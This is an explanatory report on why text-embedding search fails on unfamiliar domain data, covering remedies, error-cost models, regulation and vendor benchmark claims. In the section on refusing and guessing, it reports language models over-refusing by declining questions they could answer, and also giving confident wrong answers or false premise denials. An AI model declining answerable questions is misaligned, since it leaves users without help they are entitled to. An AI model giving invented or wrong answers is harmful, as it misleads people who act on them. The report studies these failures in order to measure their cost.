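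Low confidence is a useful warning, but high confidence on unfamiliar text is not much reassurance. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which calibration, and accuracy estimates based on confidence, got worse under shift. A collapsed head could also be very confident while giving every text the same answer.

### Fine-tuning on the new domain

Once labeled errors confirm a problem, the operator can add training data from other domains, but this may not be enough. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), pooling several benchmarks did not fully prevent losses on new ones. For search, the more direct remedy is to continue the encoder's contrastive training on pairs from the target domain.

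The company collects queries and the passages that answer them, either from its search logs or by having a language model write questions about its documents. It then runs each query through the current encoder and takes high-ranking wrong passages as hard negatives, such as the canteen page for "reset Quelbrix password". For that query, the right page has a similarity of 0.95 and the canteen page 1.00, so the contrastive loss is 0.97 with τ at 0.1. If the encoder learned the product's name and the similarities became 0.96 and 0.82, the loss would fall to 0.22.

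A hard negative, which is a high-ranking passage that nobody marked as relevant, may in fact answer the query. Training would then push a right answer away from the query, so somebody should check at least a sample of the hard negatives.

The database company MongoDB says fine-tuning generally needs several thousand training pairs and takes from several hours to several days. The choice of pairs also matters. The network equipment maker Cisco found that general encoders struggled most with rare terms such as bug IDs, product identifiers and firmware versions. For its next round of training, it planned to generate more questions about those terms and use 10 hard negatives per query instead of 5. It was also exploring using passages exactly as its live system cuts them, since an answer may be buried in a longer text.

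Dell had a problem much like the one in the Quelbrix example. Its employees use an AI tool to search internal sources such as GitHub, Jira and Confluence. According to Le Fil IA's *Présentation : affiner son modèle d'embedding pour améliorer la recherche* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an InfoQ presentation, the tool systematically failed on company terminology and on products such as PowerScale, CloudIQ and PowerProtect. The team fine-tuned open-source encoders with hard negatives and the contrastive loss, and used a language model to judge the results in production.

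According to the summary, the failures occurred because Dell's internal vocabulary is absent from public training data. That is plausible for internal jargon, but the product names probably do appear in public data, because Dell sells these products and publishes documentation for them. The names may have been too rare in that data.

In the abstract of the talk *Finetuning Your Embedding Model for Better Search*, Shalom (2026), the Dell scientist who led the work, promises lessons on when to fine-tune and when not to. Neither the abstract nor the summary gives scores from before and after fine-tuning. The case is therefore good evidence that the problem occurs in a large company, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning helped. The chemistry encoder of Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues is better evidence on that point, though its training set was very large.

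### Further pre-training on domain text

A company with many documents but few queries can first train the encoder to predict hidden words in those documents. For example, training might hide "Quelbrix" in "Restart the Quelbrix server before resetting passwords" and have the model predict it from the other words. jxnl.co (2025) describes how Glean, which makes search software for companies, does this to teach encoders its customers' jargon and product names. The method needs no labels, but it doesn't teach the model to match queries with passages, so contrastive training has to follow.

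Further pre-training can also make embeddings worse. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) continued BERT's training on seven text collections, including film reviews, tweets and medical abstracts. They then trained simple heads on the embeddings for nine tasks, with 100 to 1,000 labeled examples each. Scores rose most when the extra text came from the same domain as the task, while text from another domain raised some scores and lowered others.

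Similarity between the extra text and the task's text explained much of the difference. One of their measures is n-gram coverage:

coverage = (distinct n-grams in the task's text that also occur in the extra text) / (distinct n-grams in the task's text)

An n-gram here is a word or a short sequence of words. If a sample of support messages contains 1,000 distinct n-grams and the company's manuals contain 700 of them, coverage is 70%. Across all the tasks, coverage correlated with the improvement in the heads' performance at 0.74. A company can calculate coverage before paying for training, so it could check whether manuals written by engineers are close enough to messages written by customers. The study used BERT without contrastive training, so the correlation may differ for modern encoders.

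### Alignment on frozen embeddings

Alignment needs no labels from the target domain, but Zhao and colleagues showed that it has theoretical limits. Tran and colleagues tried it on frozen encoders in the July 2026 study whose head scored 0.31 on financial news.

The heads were trained on about 72,000 Yelp and Amazon reviews, then tested on film reviews and financial news. Since the encoders were frozen, the alignment acted on the first layers of the head, which turn the embeddings into new lists of numbers. DANN adds a second small network, the discriminator, that predicts the domain from those numbers. Training improves the discriminator but reverses the sign of the correction it sends back to the head's first layers, so those layers learn to make the domain hard to predict. MMD instead adds the discrepancy between the two domains to the loss. A third, contrastive method uses only source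 labels and pulls reviews with the same sentiment together.

total loss = classification loss + 0.1 × DANN loss + 0.05 × MMD² + 0.05 × contrastive loss

On film reviews, no combination of the methods raised any encoder's macro F1 by more than 0.003, and all three together lowered the score of FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, from 0.856 to 0.828. Film reviews are so similar to product reviews that the heads already scored about 0.86 to 0.93 without alignment.

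The results on financial news varied much more. The first three columns are sizes of Qwen3-Embedding:

| Training method | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
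| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |
| All three, with film reviews first | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.944 | 0.731 |

Alignment raised the smallest model's score from 0.309 to 0.637, while DANN lowered FinBERT's from 0.902 to 0.796. Tran and colleagues conclude that alignment helps when an encoder lacks knowledge of the target domain and hurts when the encoder already has that knowledge, because DANN removes the features that make financial text distinctive. This would fit the theory, but the evidence is thin.

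The financial test set had only 93 items, so FinBERT's drop of 0.106 corresponds to about ten of them. Most of the scores also come from one training run each. The researchers repeated runs only for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.118 between runs. If FinBERT's scores vary as much, its drop could easily be due to chance. The smallest model's gain of 0.328 is harder to attribute to chance, although its starting score was lower than it would have earned by always answering "positive".

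The FinBERT results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation that DANN erased useful financial features. FinBERT scored 0.891 when DANN was combined with MMD, almost as high as without adaptation, and a second alignment method should not have restored erased features. FinBERT's high starting score may be partly due to contamination, since the paper warns that models may have seen these public test sets during training.

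Another problem is that the researchers took the unlabeled texts for DANN and MMD from the same 93 items they used for testing. The labels stayed hidden, but the head could still adjust to those particular texts. The paper acknowledges that the scores don't represent performance on unseen data. A company that aligned a head on March's news and used it in April might gain less.

The largest effect in the table came from the order of training. With all three methods, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.428 when its head adapted directly to financial news and 0.944 when the head adapted to film reviews first. The researchers can't fully explain this. As long as training order can change a score by more than 0.5, the table is a poor basis for choosing an alignment method. A company would do better to label a few target examples, which helped Zeng and colleagues' heads even with only 32.

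### Reranking

A company can leave the encoder unchanged and adapt the cross-encoder, or reranker, that reorders its results. The index doesn't have to change, because the reranker runs only after the first search. Cisco planned to fine-tune its reranker at a later stage. Reranking adds a delay to each search, and a general reranker may not have been trained on the new domain either.

Comparing how often the right page appears in the top five results and in the top 100 shows whether reranking is worth trying. If the right page is in the top five for 55 of 100 test queries and in the top 100 for 85, a perfect reranker that reorders the top 100 could raise the first figure to 85. The other 15 queries need a better encoder, or a hybrid search that also matches words. If the right page is in the top 100 for only 60 queries, reranking can bring it into the top five for at most five more, and fine-tuning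 the encoder is the better choice.

### What fine-tuning can cost elsewhere

Fine-tuning changes weights that the encoder uses for every text, so it can damage performance outside the new domain. MongoDB says that fine-tuning done properly preserves general language ability, but that overly narrow training can make a model too specialized. Tests showed this damage in the encoder that got better at Chinese image captions but worse at finding videos by title.

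The net effect of fine-tuning depends on what people search for. If 90% of a company's queries concern its products, and fine-tuning helps 10% of those but spoils 20% of the rest, it helps 9 queries in 100 and harms 2. If only 10% of queries concern its products, at the same rates it helps 1 in 100 and harms 18. A company should therefore test the old and new encoders on ordinary queries as well as specialist ones. It can also mix general pairs into the training data, though the encoder then learns the new domain more slowly.

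### Why a new encoder needs a new index

A search system must embed its queries with the same model as its stored passages, as *Fine-Tuning Text Embeddings For Domain-Specific Search* explains. Two equally good encoders can give the same text different vectors. Suppose the old encoder represents order cancellations as (1, 0) and opening hours as (0, 1), and the new one does the reverse. A query about cancelling an order becomes (0, 1), and the old index returns the page on opening hours with a similarity of 1.

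If the two encoders produce lists of different lengths, the software usually reports an error. If the lengths match, as they normally do after fine-tuning, the search keeps running but returns worse results. Ganglani (2026), in *Evaluate EmbeddingGemma 2 Multilingual RAG [2026]*, warns that swapping encoders in a live system can quietly break it, and recommends regression tests and a careful rollout.

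Changing the encoder therefore usually means embedding the whole collection again. At 1,000 passages a second, 20 million passages take about five and a half hours. The company needs the original texts, and to switch without interruption it has to store both the old and new indexes for a while. It could avoid this by fine-tuning only the part that embeds queries and leaving the stored embeddings alone, but that can't restore a product name that the old encoder left out of the passage embeddings.

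Replacing the encoder affects more than the index. Heads need retraining, as Mattioli and colleagues' failed transfers showed, and minimum similarity scores need resetting. The drift detector's old reference texts also need to be embedded with the new model. Otherwise the detector will register a huge shift on the day of the change, even if what customers write hasn't changed.

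## What errors on new data cost a business

Suppose a company is choosing between two encoders for its support search. Encoder A errs on 4% of queries about familiar subjects and 20% of queries about new ones, while encoder B errs on 5% of the familiar queries and 10% of the new ones. Which one costs less depends on how many queries are about new subjects and what an error costs.

### When the more robust model pays

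Let N be the number of queries, s the share of them on new data, and c the average cost of an error. Then

cost = N × [(1 − s) × error on familiar data + s × error on new data] × c

For 100,000 queries a year, the formula gives these numbers of errors:

| Share of new queries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 4,800 | 5,250 |
| 10% | 5,600 | 5,500 |
| 30% | 8,800 | 6,500 |
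| 60% | 13,600 | 8,000 |

B makes one more error than A per 100 familiar queries and ten fewer per 100 new ones. If s is the share of queries that are new, the two effects cancel when (1 − s) × 1 = s × 10, so B makes fewer errors overall once s exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If 30% of the company's 100,000 queries a year are new, B avoids a net 2,300 errors. If each error costs $20, that is worth $46,000 a year, and the company should not pay more than that for B, including the cost of embedding its documents again.

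The break-even share depends heavily on the measured error rates. Suppose the company's own test had 100 new queries, and on 20 of them one model failed and the other succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for B's 10-point advantage would run from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. Even if the error rates on familiar queries are exact, the break-even share could be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

Errors on new data may also cost more than errors on familiar data. Staff who know the old products will spot a wrong answer about them, but may believe one about a product launched last week. If an error on a new query costs five times as much as one on a familiar query, B is cheaper once new queries exceed about 2% of all queries.

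### What checking changes

A company can also pay people to check answers before anyone acts on them. The total is then

cost = uncaught errors × c + answers checked × cost per check

Suppose a check costs $1, reviewers catch 80% of the errors they look for, and an uncaught error still costs $20. With 30% new queries, the yearly costs are:

| Answers checked | Model A | Model B | Saving from B |
|---|---|---|---|
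| None | $176,000 | $130,000 | $46,000 |
| All | $135,200 | $126,000 | $9,200 |
| New queries only | $110,000 | $112,000 | −$2,000 |

Checking removes most of B's advantage, because reviewers catch many of A's extra errors. If they check only the new queries, A is slightly cheaper.

A check pays for itself if the error rate × the share of errors caught × the cost of an error (c) is more than the check costs. For A's new queries, checking saves an average of 0.20 × 0.80 × $20, or $3.20, for each dollar spent. For its familiar queries, it saves only $0.64, so checking those loses money.

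The third row assumes that the company can tell which queries are new, which drift detectors do imperfectly. It also assumes that reviewers are attentive. If they catch only half of the errors on new queries, B is again $16,000 cheaper.

### From a missed passage to an answer

The cost of a search error varies widely depending on what the AI assistant does next, so a single figure can mislead. For example, the search step might return the canteen page for the employee who wants to reset a Quelbrix password. The assistant may say that it can't find the answer, and the employee calls the help desk. It may give the canteen app's instructions as if they were for Quelbrix, and the employee locks the account. Or it may notice the mismatch, search again and find the right page, which takes a few more seconds.

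*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) measured how often such misses end in a refusal, a wrong answer or a right one. The researchers took 400 questions from each of three datasets and removed the passages that supported the answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from Wikipedia, a system with hybrid search refused 66% of the questions, answered 16% wrongly and answered 18% correctly. On another dataset, 2Wiki, it refused 91% and answered 5% wrongly.

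Suppose a refusal costs $5 in help-desk time, a wrong answer costs $50 and a right answer costs nothing. At the HotpotQA rates, an average miss costs

0.66 × $5 + 0.16 × $50 = $11.30

Only about one miss in six ends in a wrong answer, but wrong answers account for 71% of the cost. A company's own figures could be worse, because a language model is more likely to have learned a fact from Wikipedia than an internal procedure, so fewer misses would end in a right answer.

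The type of search also affects how misses divide between refusals and wrong answers. When the language model searched by combining exact words instead, the HotpotQA refusal rate rose to 73% and the rate of wrong answers fell to 11%, which brings the average cost of a miss down to about $9.20. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* attributes this to the clearer sign of missing evidence that exact-word searches give. Repeated failures to match required words suggest that the evidence may be missing, whereas hybrid search may still return related passages that don't support an answer.

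*IRB* (2026) sorts cases by whether the search succeeded and whether the model already knew the answer:

| | Search finds the right passage | Search misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Redundant | Resilience |
| **Model doesn't know it** | Augmentation | Hopeless |

Questions about a company's own products and procedures fall mostly in the bottom row, where a miss is most costly. But every model made some errors even in the "redundant" case, so a perfect encoder would not eliminate the cost of errors.

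In *Legal RAG Bench*, about two extra search errors produced one extra wrong answer. Replacing the Kanon 2 embedding model with OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large lowered retrieval accuracy by 34 points and the share of correct answers by 17.5. Switching the language model from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the share of correct answers by only 1.6 points. The two-to-one ratio doesn't hold for every embedding model, though. Google's Gemini Embedding 001 found the right passage slightly more often than OpenAI's model (53% against 52%), but answers based on its results were correct less often (74.0% against 76.5%).

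### Refusing and guessing

Operators can influence what a model does when a search misses the relevant text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the retrieved text and then given three passages on other topics. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer without any passages. With this instruction, a missed search can deprive the user of an answer the model could have given, but it doesn't produce a wrong one.

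The instruction to abstain is less reliable when the retrieved text looks relevant. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a study of small models in which this instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. Unfamiliar terms are likely to produce misleading evidence. If the encoder fails to capture the name "Quelbrix" in a question about passwords, the search still returns pages about passwords, which look relevant.

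Leung and colleagues describe a wrong answer of this kind. A user asked how much the company Green Fields raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing that month, which an investor could take as fact.

A response that looks like a refusal can cause a similar problem. Thakur and colleagues found that models sometimes responded to unanswerable questions by denying the premise, for example by saying that an item doesn't exist. These denials made up 32.4% of responses without retrieval and 13.8% with a single search. A customer who is told that a product doesn't exist may give up instead of asking someone else, as they might after hearing "I don't know", so a company that counts both responses as refusals will underestimate its costs.

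Commercial products differ widely in how readily they guess. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested several systems on questions that the supplied documents didn't cover. The share that each system answered instead of declining ranged from 0% to 98%. The paper concludes that the main risk comes from each product's policy on when to decline. It calls one product "the vendor system", so its authors may have an interest in the comparison.

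Too much caution also hurts a business. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer even though the passages contained enough information. A large Qwen3 model declined 12% of the time, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to decline more often.

The latest figures for leading models come from a test of factual recall without documents, so they indicate a model's general tendency to guess and not its error rate in a RAG system. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

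wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

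These rates leave out how often a model is right. The test's net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which makes it possible to work out the full split. The last two columns apply a cost of $50 per wrong answer to 100 questions, and count partial answers as refusals:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Cost if a refusal costs $5 | Cost if a refusal costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
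| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | $645 | $780 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | $935 | $1,190 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | $435 | $990 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | $350 | $1,100 |

A company needs to know what a refusal costs it before it can say which model is safer for its purposes. If refusals are cheap, the combined cost of errors and refusals is lowest for Gemini 4 Argon, although it answers the fewest questions correctly. If refusals are expensive, the combined cost is lowest for Claude Fable 5.2, even though it gives a wrong answer instead of refusing on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

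### Losses on record

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. After his grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterward, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

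The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the ruling can't establish whether a search step failed. Nothing in the case shows a distribution shift, and bereavement fares are a familiar topic for an airline. The case does show that a business can be legally liable for a chatbot's wrong answer, and that a small claim can bring a lot of bad publicity.

In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report cited works that don't exist, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model to help prepare it. Invented references come from guessing, and no one has shown that unfamiliar data played a part in this case.

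The case closest to a shift in the data is that of Zillow, an American property website that bought homes to resell, relying partly on its own price forecasts. In November 2021 it announced it was closing this business, after writing down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter. Its chief executive said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

That is consistent with using a model in conditions unlike those in its training data. But Zillow also decided how aggressively to bid, and it had paused purchases in October because of a backlog of renovations. It published no analysis separating the model's errors from these causes, so distribution shift is a plausible but unproven explanation. The forecasts were based mainly on property data, so the case offers little evidence about text embeddings.

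### What surveys of firms measure

Surveys report losses much more often than court records or company announcements do, but they define a loss broadly. EY, a consultancy that sells advice on managing AI risks, questioned 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue for its *Responsible AI Pulse* survey of October 2025. Of these executives, 99% reported financial losses from "AI-related risks", and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY put the average loss at $4.4 million.

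Those risks include breaking AI regulations and missing sustainability goals, which were more common than any type of faulty output. So the $4.4 million is not an estimate of losses from inaccurate answers, let alone from inaccurate answers on new data.

McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, which surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in June and July 2025, asked about inaccuracy more directly. Of those whose organizations used AI, 51% had seen at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third of respondents reported consequences of inaccurate output. The question didn't require a financial loss, so a report that someone had to correct could count the same as a lawsuit.

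Neither survey can be used to estimate c in the cost model, because a $1 million loss might come from one bad decision or from 50,000 wrong answers at $20 each. A company will get a better estimate by sampling its own errors and adding up the staff time, refunds and lost sales that followed.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

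These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product safety law, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The first group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The original compliance date for this group was 2 August 2026. A system already on the market by the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward. However, providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

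The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A tool that ranks job applicants is likely to be high-risk, though an encoder isn't high-risk by itself. The software company that makes the tool has to meet the accuracy requirements even if it bought the encoder from someone else. A search tool for pump manuals would normally fall outside these rules.

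Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in its robustness provisions. Article 15 requires a provider to state accuracy, but not to give separate figures for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If model A were part of a high-risk system, its provider could report 96% accuracy from a test on familiar queries, even though a customer with 30% new queries would get about 91%. The requirement of consistent performance might rule this out, but the Commission only has to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring it.

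### Guidance for American banks

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance for banks on the risks of models with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance describes checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, which can reveal concept shift that a drift detector would miss.

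The guidance covers models that banks buy as well as those they build. It advises banks to validate the models they buy and monitor the results, even when the seller withholds its code, data or methods.

The guidance is not binding, and the regulators write that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

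The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. A classifier that sorts customers' complaints by their embeddings is probably within its scope, but an assistant that writes answers from retrieved passages isn't, even if both use the same encoder and fail on the same unfamiliar terms. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency says that it and the other two regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. Until they issue something more specific, the guidance leaves each bank to decide what controls such an assistant needs.

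## How robustness is sold, and whether buyers can check it

In February 2025 the database company MongoDB bought Voyage AI, which makes embedding models and rerankers. Bloomberg reported a price of $220 million, according to PYMNTS's *MongoDB Acquires Voyage AI to Combat Hallucinations*. MongoDB (2025) justified the purchase by saying that the risk of hallucination was limiting the use of AI for critical work such as cancer screening and legal advice. It said hallucinations happen mainly because models lack context about a company's own data, and it offered accurate retrieval as the remedy.

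By June 2026 MongoDB was also arguing that inaccurate retrieval costs customers money. According to its *Retrieval Accuracy Is Now a Competitive Advantage* (2026), an AI agent that retrieves the wrong passage takes a wrong step and tries again, and the customer pays for the extra tokens.

### What the sellers claim

Three other companies launched encoders in late 2026. Cohere's *Embed 5* appeared on September 30. Modi (2026), in *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*, introduced Microsoft's model on November 17, and Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, described Nvidia's on December 1. Microsoft and Nvidia both cite ViDoRe v3, a benchmark for searching reports and manuals that contain charts, tables and scanned pages. The table sorts the four sellers' headline claims by what they are about:

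| Product | General accuracy | Named kinds of document | Data new to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI's models | "Industry-leading" | Legal, financial, code | "Highest-rated zero-shot models" on Hugging Face |
| Cohere Embed 5 Pro | Highest average of the models Cohere tested | Financial data, parsed PDFs, visually rich documents | – |
| Microsoft Embedding 1 | Level with OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large on BEIR | First in its size class on ViDoRe v3 | – |
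| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Embed | State of the art on RTEB | Best single-vector model on ViDoRe v3 | RTEB, in principle |

The last column matters most for robustness and has the least evidence behind it. In its announcement, MongoDB doesn't name the test on which Voyage AI's models were the highest-rated. It probably means MTEB, whose zero-shot label depends on what developers disclose about their training data.

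Oldridge reports that Nvidia ranked first on RTEB as of November 30, 2026. By then the ranking no longer used the benchmark's private datasets, so the result is based only on public data.

Microsoft's two results also show that a score on one kind of document is a poor guide to performance on another. On BEIR, which contains only text, Microsoft Embedding 1 scored 55.29 out of 100. OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large, an old model that came 12th of 25 in Sarı's comparison, scored 55.43. A company with scanned manuals therefore has much more reason to try Microsoft's model than a company with plain-text contracts does.

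### How several models can be "best" at once

Sellers claimed first place at least five times in 2026. Two of the claims came from Nvidia's *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) and from Microsoft (2026), which announced the open-source Harrier series of encoders.

| Model | Test | Compared with | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia ColEmbed V2 (8 billion) | ViDoRe v3 | All models | February 3 |
| Microsoft Harrier | Multilingual MTEB | All models | April 6 |
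| Cohere Embed 5 Pro | Average over Cohere's tests | Models that Cohere tested | September 30 |
| Microsoft Embedding 1 | ViDoRe v3 | Models in its size class | November 16 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Embed | ViDoRe v3 | Single-vector models | November 30 |

All five claims can be true. For example, Microsoft says its new model beats Embed 5 Pro on ViDoRe v3. This doesn't contradict Cohere's claim, because Cohere used a different set of tests and finished them before Microsoft's model came out.

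The distinction between single-vector and multi-vector models has practical consequences. The encoders described so far mostly produce one vector for a whole passage. A multi-vector model, also called a late-interaction model, keeps one for each token. To score a document, the software finds the best match in the document for each token of the query and adds up the similarities:

score = Σ (highest similarity between this query token and any document token)

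With multi-vector output, a search for "reset Quelbrix password" would match each piece of the product's name separately instead of averaging it with the other words. This output raised Microsoft Embedding 1's score on ViDoRe v3 by nearly 6 points, but it needs more storage. A page with 1,250 tokens needs 1,250 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 2.5 megabytes. Customers can ask for 32 vectors of 128 numbers instead, which take up 8 kilobytes but lower the score by about 3.4 points.

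A seller can also advertise only the test suite on which its model did best. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) reports that its multi-vector encoder averaged 0.656 on 18 multilingual search tasks, the highest of the models compared. On ten English tasks, the same encoder scored 0.509, while a Perplexity model scored 0.567. The paper prints both results and recommends its smaller text-only encoder for collections without images.

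### Independent comparisons

Sarı's test included Cohere's and Voyage AI's current models. The 95% confidence interval for the leader, Voyage 4 Large, ran from 0.817 to 0.884. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Sarı found no significant difference between that model and five others, including one that scored 0.067 lower. So the order of the top models could easily change with another 200 questions.

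Larger gaps did hold up. Both Embed 5 models were significantly better than Cohere's previous encoder, which supports Cohere's claim of progress. The results by field are less kind to its claim about financial data:

| Field | Best model | Its score | Cohere Embed 5 Pro | Voyage 4 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Voyage 4 Large | 0.838 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Contracts | Cohere Embed 5 Fast | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.704 |
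| Technical support | Cohere Embed 5 Pro | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.887 |
| Medicine | Voyage 4 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.978 |

A different model came first in each field. Embed 5 Pro came fifth in finance, behind Cohere's own cheaper model. A buyer in finance therefore can't take Cohere's claim on trust, though the result doesn't refute it, because there were only 50 questions per field and Cohere's financial datasets may have been quite different.

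This test has other problems besides sampling error. Sarı kept only questions for which BM25 had failed to find the answer, so the test set is unlike ordinary traffic. A language model wrote the questions, and a person checked 40 of the 200. Of the distinct question–passage pairs in the models' top ten results, 87% had no relevance label and earned no credit, even if the passage answered the question. The documents were public, so the models may have been trained on them, and Sarı didn't test for this.

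Sanchez and Dehnad (2026), who come from quantitative finance, used more questions in *The Commercial Tax* and published a fuller statistical analysis. They tested 13 encoders on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. One question is about the famous bridge in the birth city of the composer of *Scanderbeg*. To answer it, the system must retrieve a passage linking the work to Vivaldi, one linking Vivaldi to Venice and one about the Rialto. The score, Recall@5, is the percentage of the needed passages that appear in the top five results.

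Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Embed-8B scored 69.79 and NV-Embed-v2 scored 69.55. On 779 questions the two tied, and they split the rest 112 to 109. The difference of 0.24 points has a confidence interval from −0.94 to 1.43. The smallest true difference that a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × standard deviation of the differences / √n

The standard deviation was 19.07 points, so 1,000 questions could detect a gap of about 1.7 points or more. With 200 questions and similar variation, a company could detect only gaps of about 3.8 points or more. Showing that two models are practically equal takes even more questions. Sanchez and Dehnad calculate that showing the two leaders are within half a point of each other would take about 12,500 questions, even if the two are exactly equal.

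The other 11 encoders were all significantly worse than the leader, by between 2.5 and 15.7 points. Most gaps in this test are therefore real. The same seems to be true of the broad order across tests, because the five encoders that appear in both studies rank identically:

| Encoder | Sanchez and Dehnad, Recall@5 | Sarı, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 67.2 | 0.785 |
| Cohere Embed v4 | 60.2 | 0.772 |
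| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 59.5 | 0.704 |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Small | 55.4 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 | 54.9 | 0.614 |

But rankings that agree on five models may still disagree on a sixth. Voyage 3.5 came third of 21 on the legal benchmark MLEB but last of the 13 here. Sanchez and Dehnad warn that their intervals account only for the choice of questions, and that another collection could change the order of the models. The tester's choice of query format also changed one Qwen encoder's score by as much as 11.6 points, more than the gap between first place and eighth.

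A company may not be allowed to use the model with the best published score. NV-Embed-v2, the strongest encoder in Velev and Spitz's test, has a license that forbids commercial use. Sanchez and Dehnad examined three leading search systems that relied on it for their best results, and none of the papers describing those systems mentioned the restriction. Until Nvidia released Nemotron-3-Embed-8B in July 2026, the best commercially usable encoder in the test scored 2.3 points lower than NV-Embed-v2.

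### Why a company might pay for robustness

A company's contracts and support tickets differ from public text and from other companies' documents, and few companies have enough labeled queries to train an encoder on them. An encoder that already works on such text would save them from having to train one. VentureBeat's *New embedding model leaderboard shakeup* reports that Google pitched Gemini Embedding as a model that works in finance, law and engineering without fine-tuning.

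Replacing an encoder is also disruptive, which is a reason to choose one that will cope with next year's documents. For most companies, testing the new encoder, retraining heads and setting new similarity thresholds probably cost more than embedding the collection again. Sarı paid $3.74 to embed about 341,000 short passages with Voyage 4 Large, so 20 million similar passages would cost about $220. The embedding fee becomes important only for very large collections. At the ratio of tokens to text that Sanchez and Dehnad measured, a terabyte contains about 225 billion tokens, which would cost $18,000 to embed at Cohere's price for Embed 5 Fast.

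Customers dislike rebuilding an index, and sellers have responded by making some of their models compatible. Embed 5 Pro and Fast share an embedding space, so a company can index its documents with one and embed its queries with the other. Nemotron 3.5 Embed can search text indexes that customers built with Nemotron 3 Embed. This compatibility makes upgrades cheaper for customers who stay with the same seller, but it doesn't help those who want to switch to a competitor's more robust model.

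If the cost model's figures are roughly right, errors cost far more than embeddings. In Sarı's test, the most expensive encoder cost $6.55 more than the cheapest. For 20 million passages, the difference would be about $384, or the cost of 19 errors at $20 each. A company that could be sure the more expensive encoder would prevent more than 19 errors should ignore the price difference.

### Why it might not

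A buyer can try an encoder before committing to it, but can't be sure from the trial that it will be robust. The fee for a trial is tiny, though labeling the results takes staff time. The trial covers only documents and queries that exist today, so the buyer can't observe how the encoder will handle a product that the company hasn't launched yet. With a hosted model, the buyer also can't be certain that the seller will keep running the version that passed the trial. Sarı notes that the model names used to call these services don't guarantee a fixed version.

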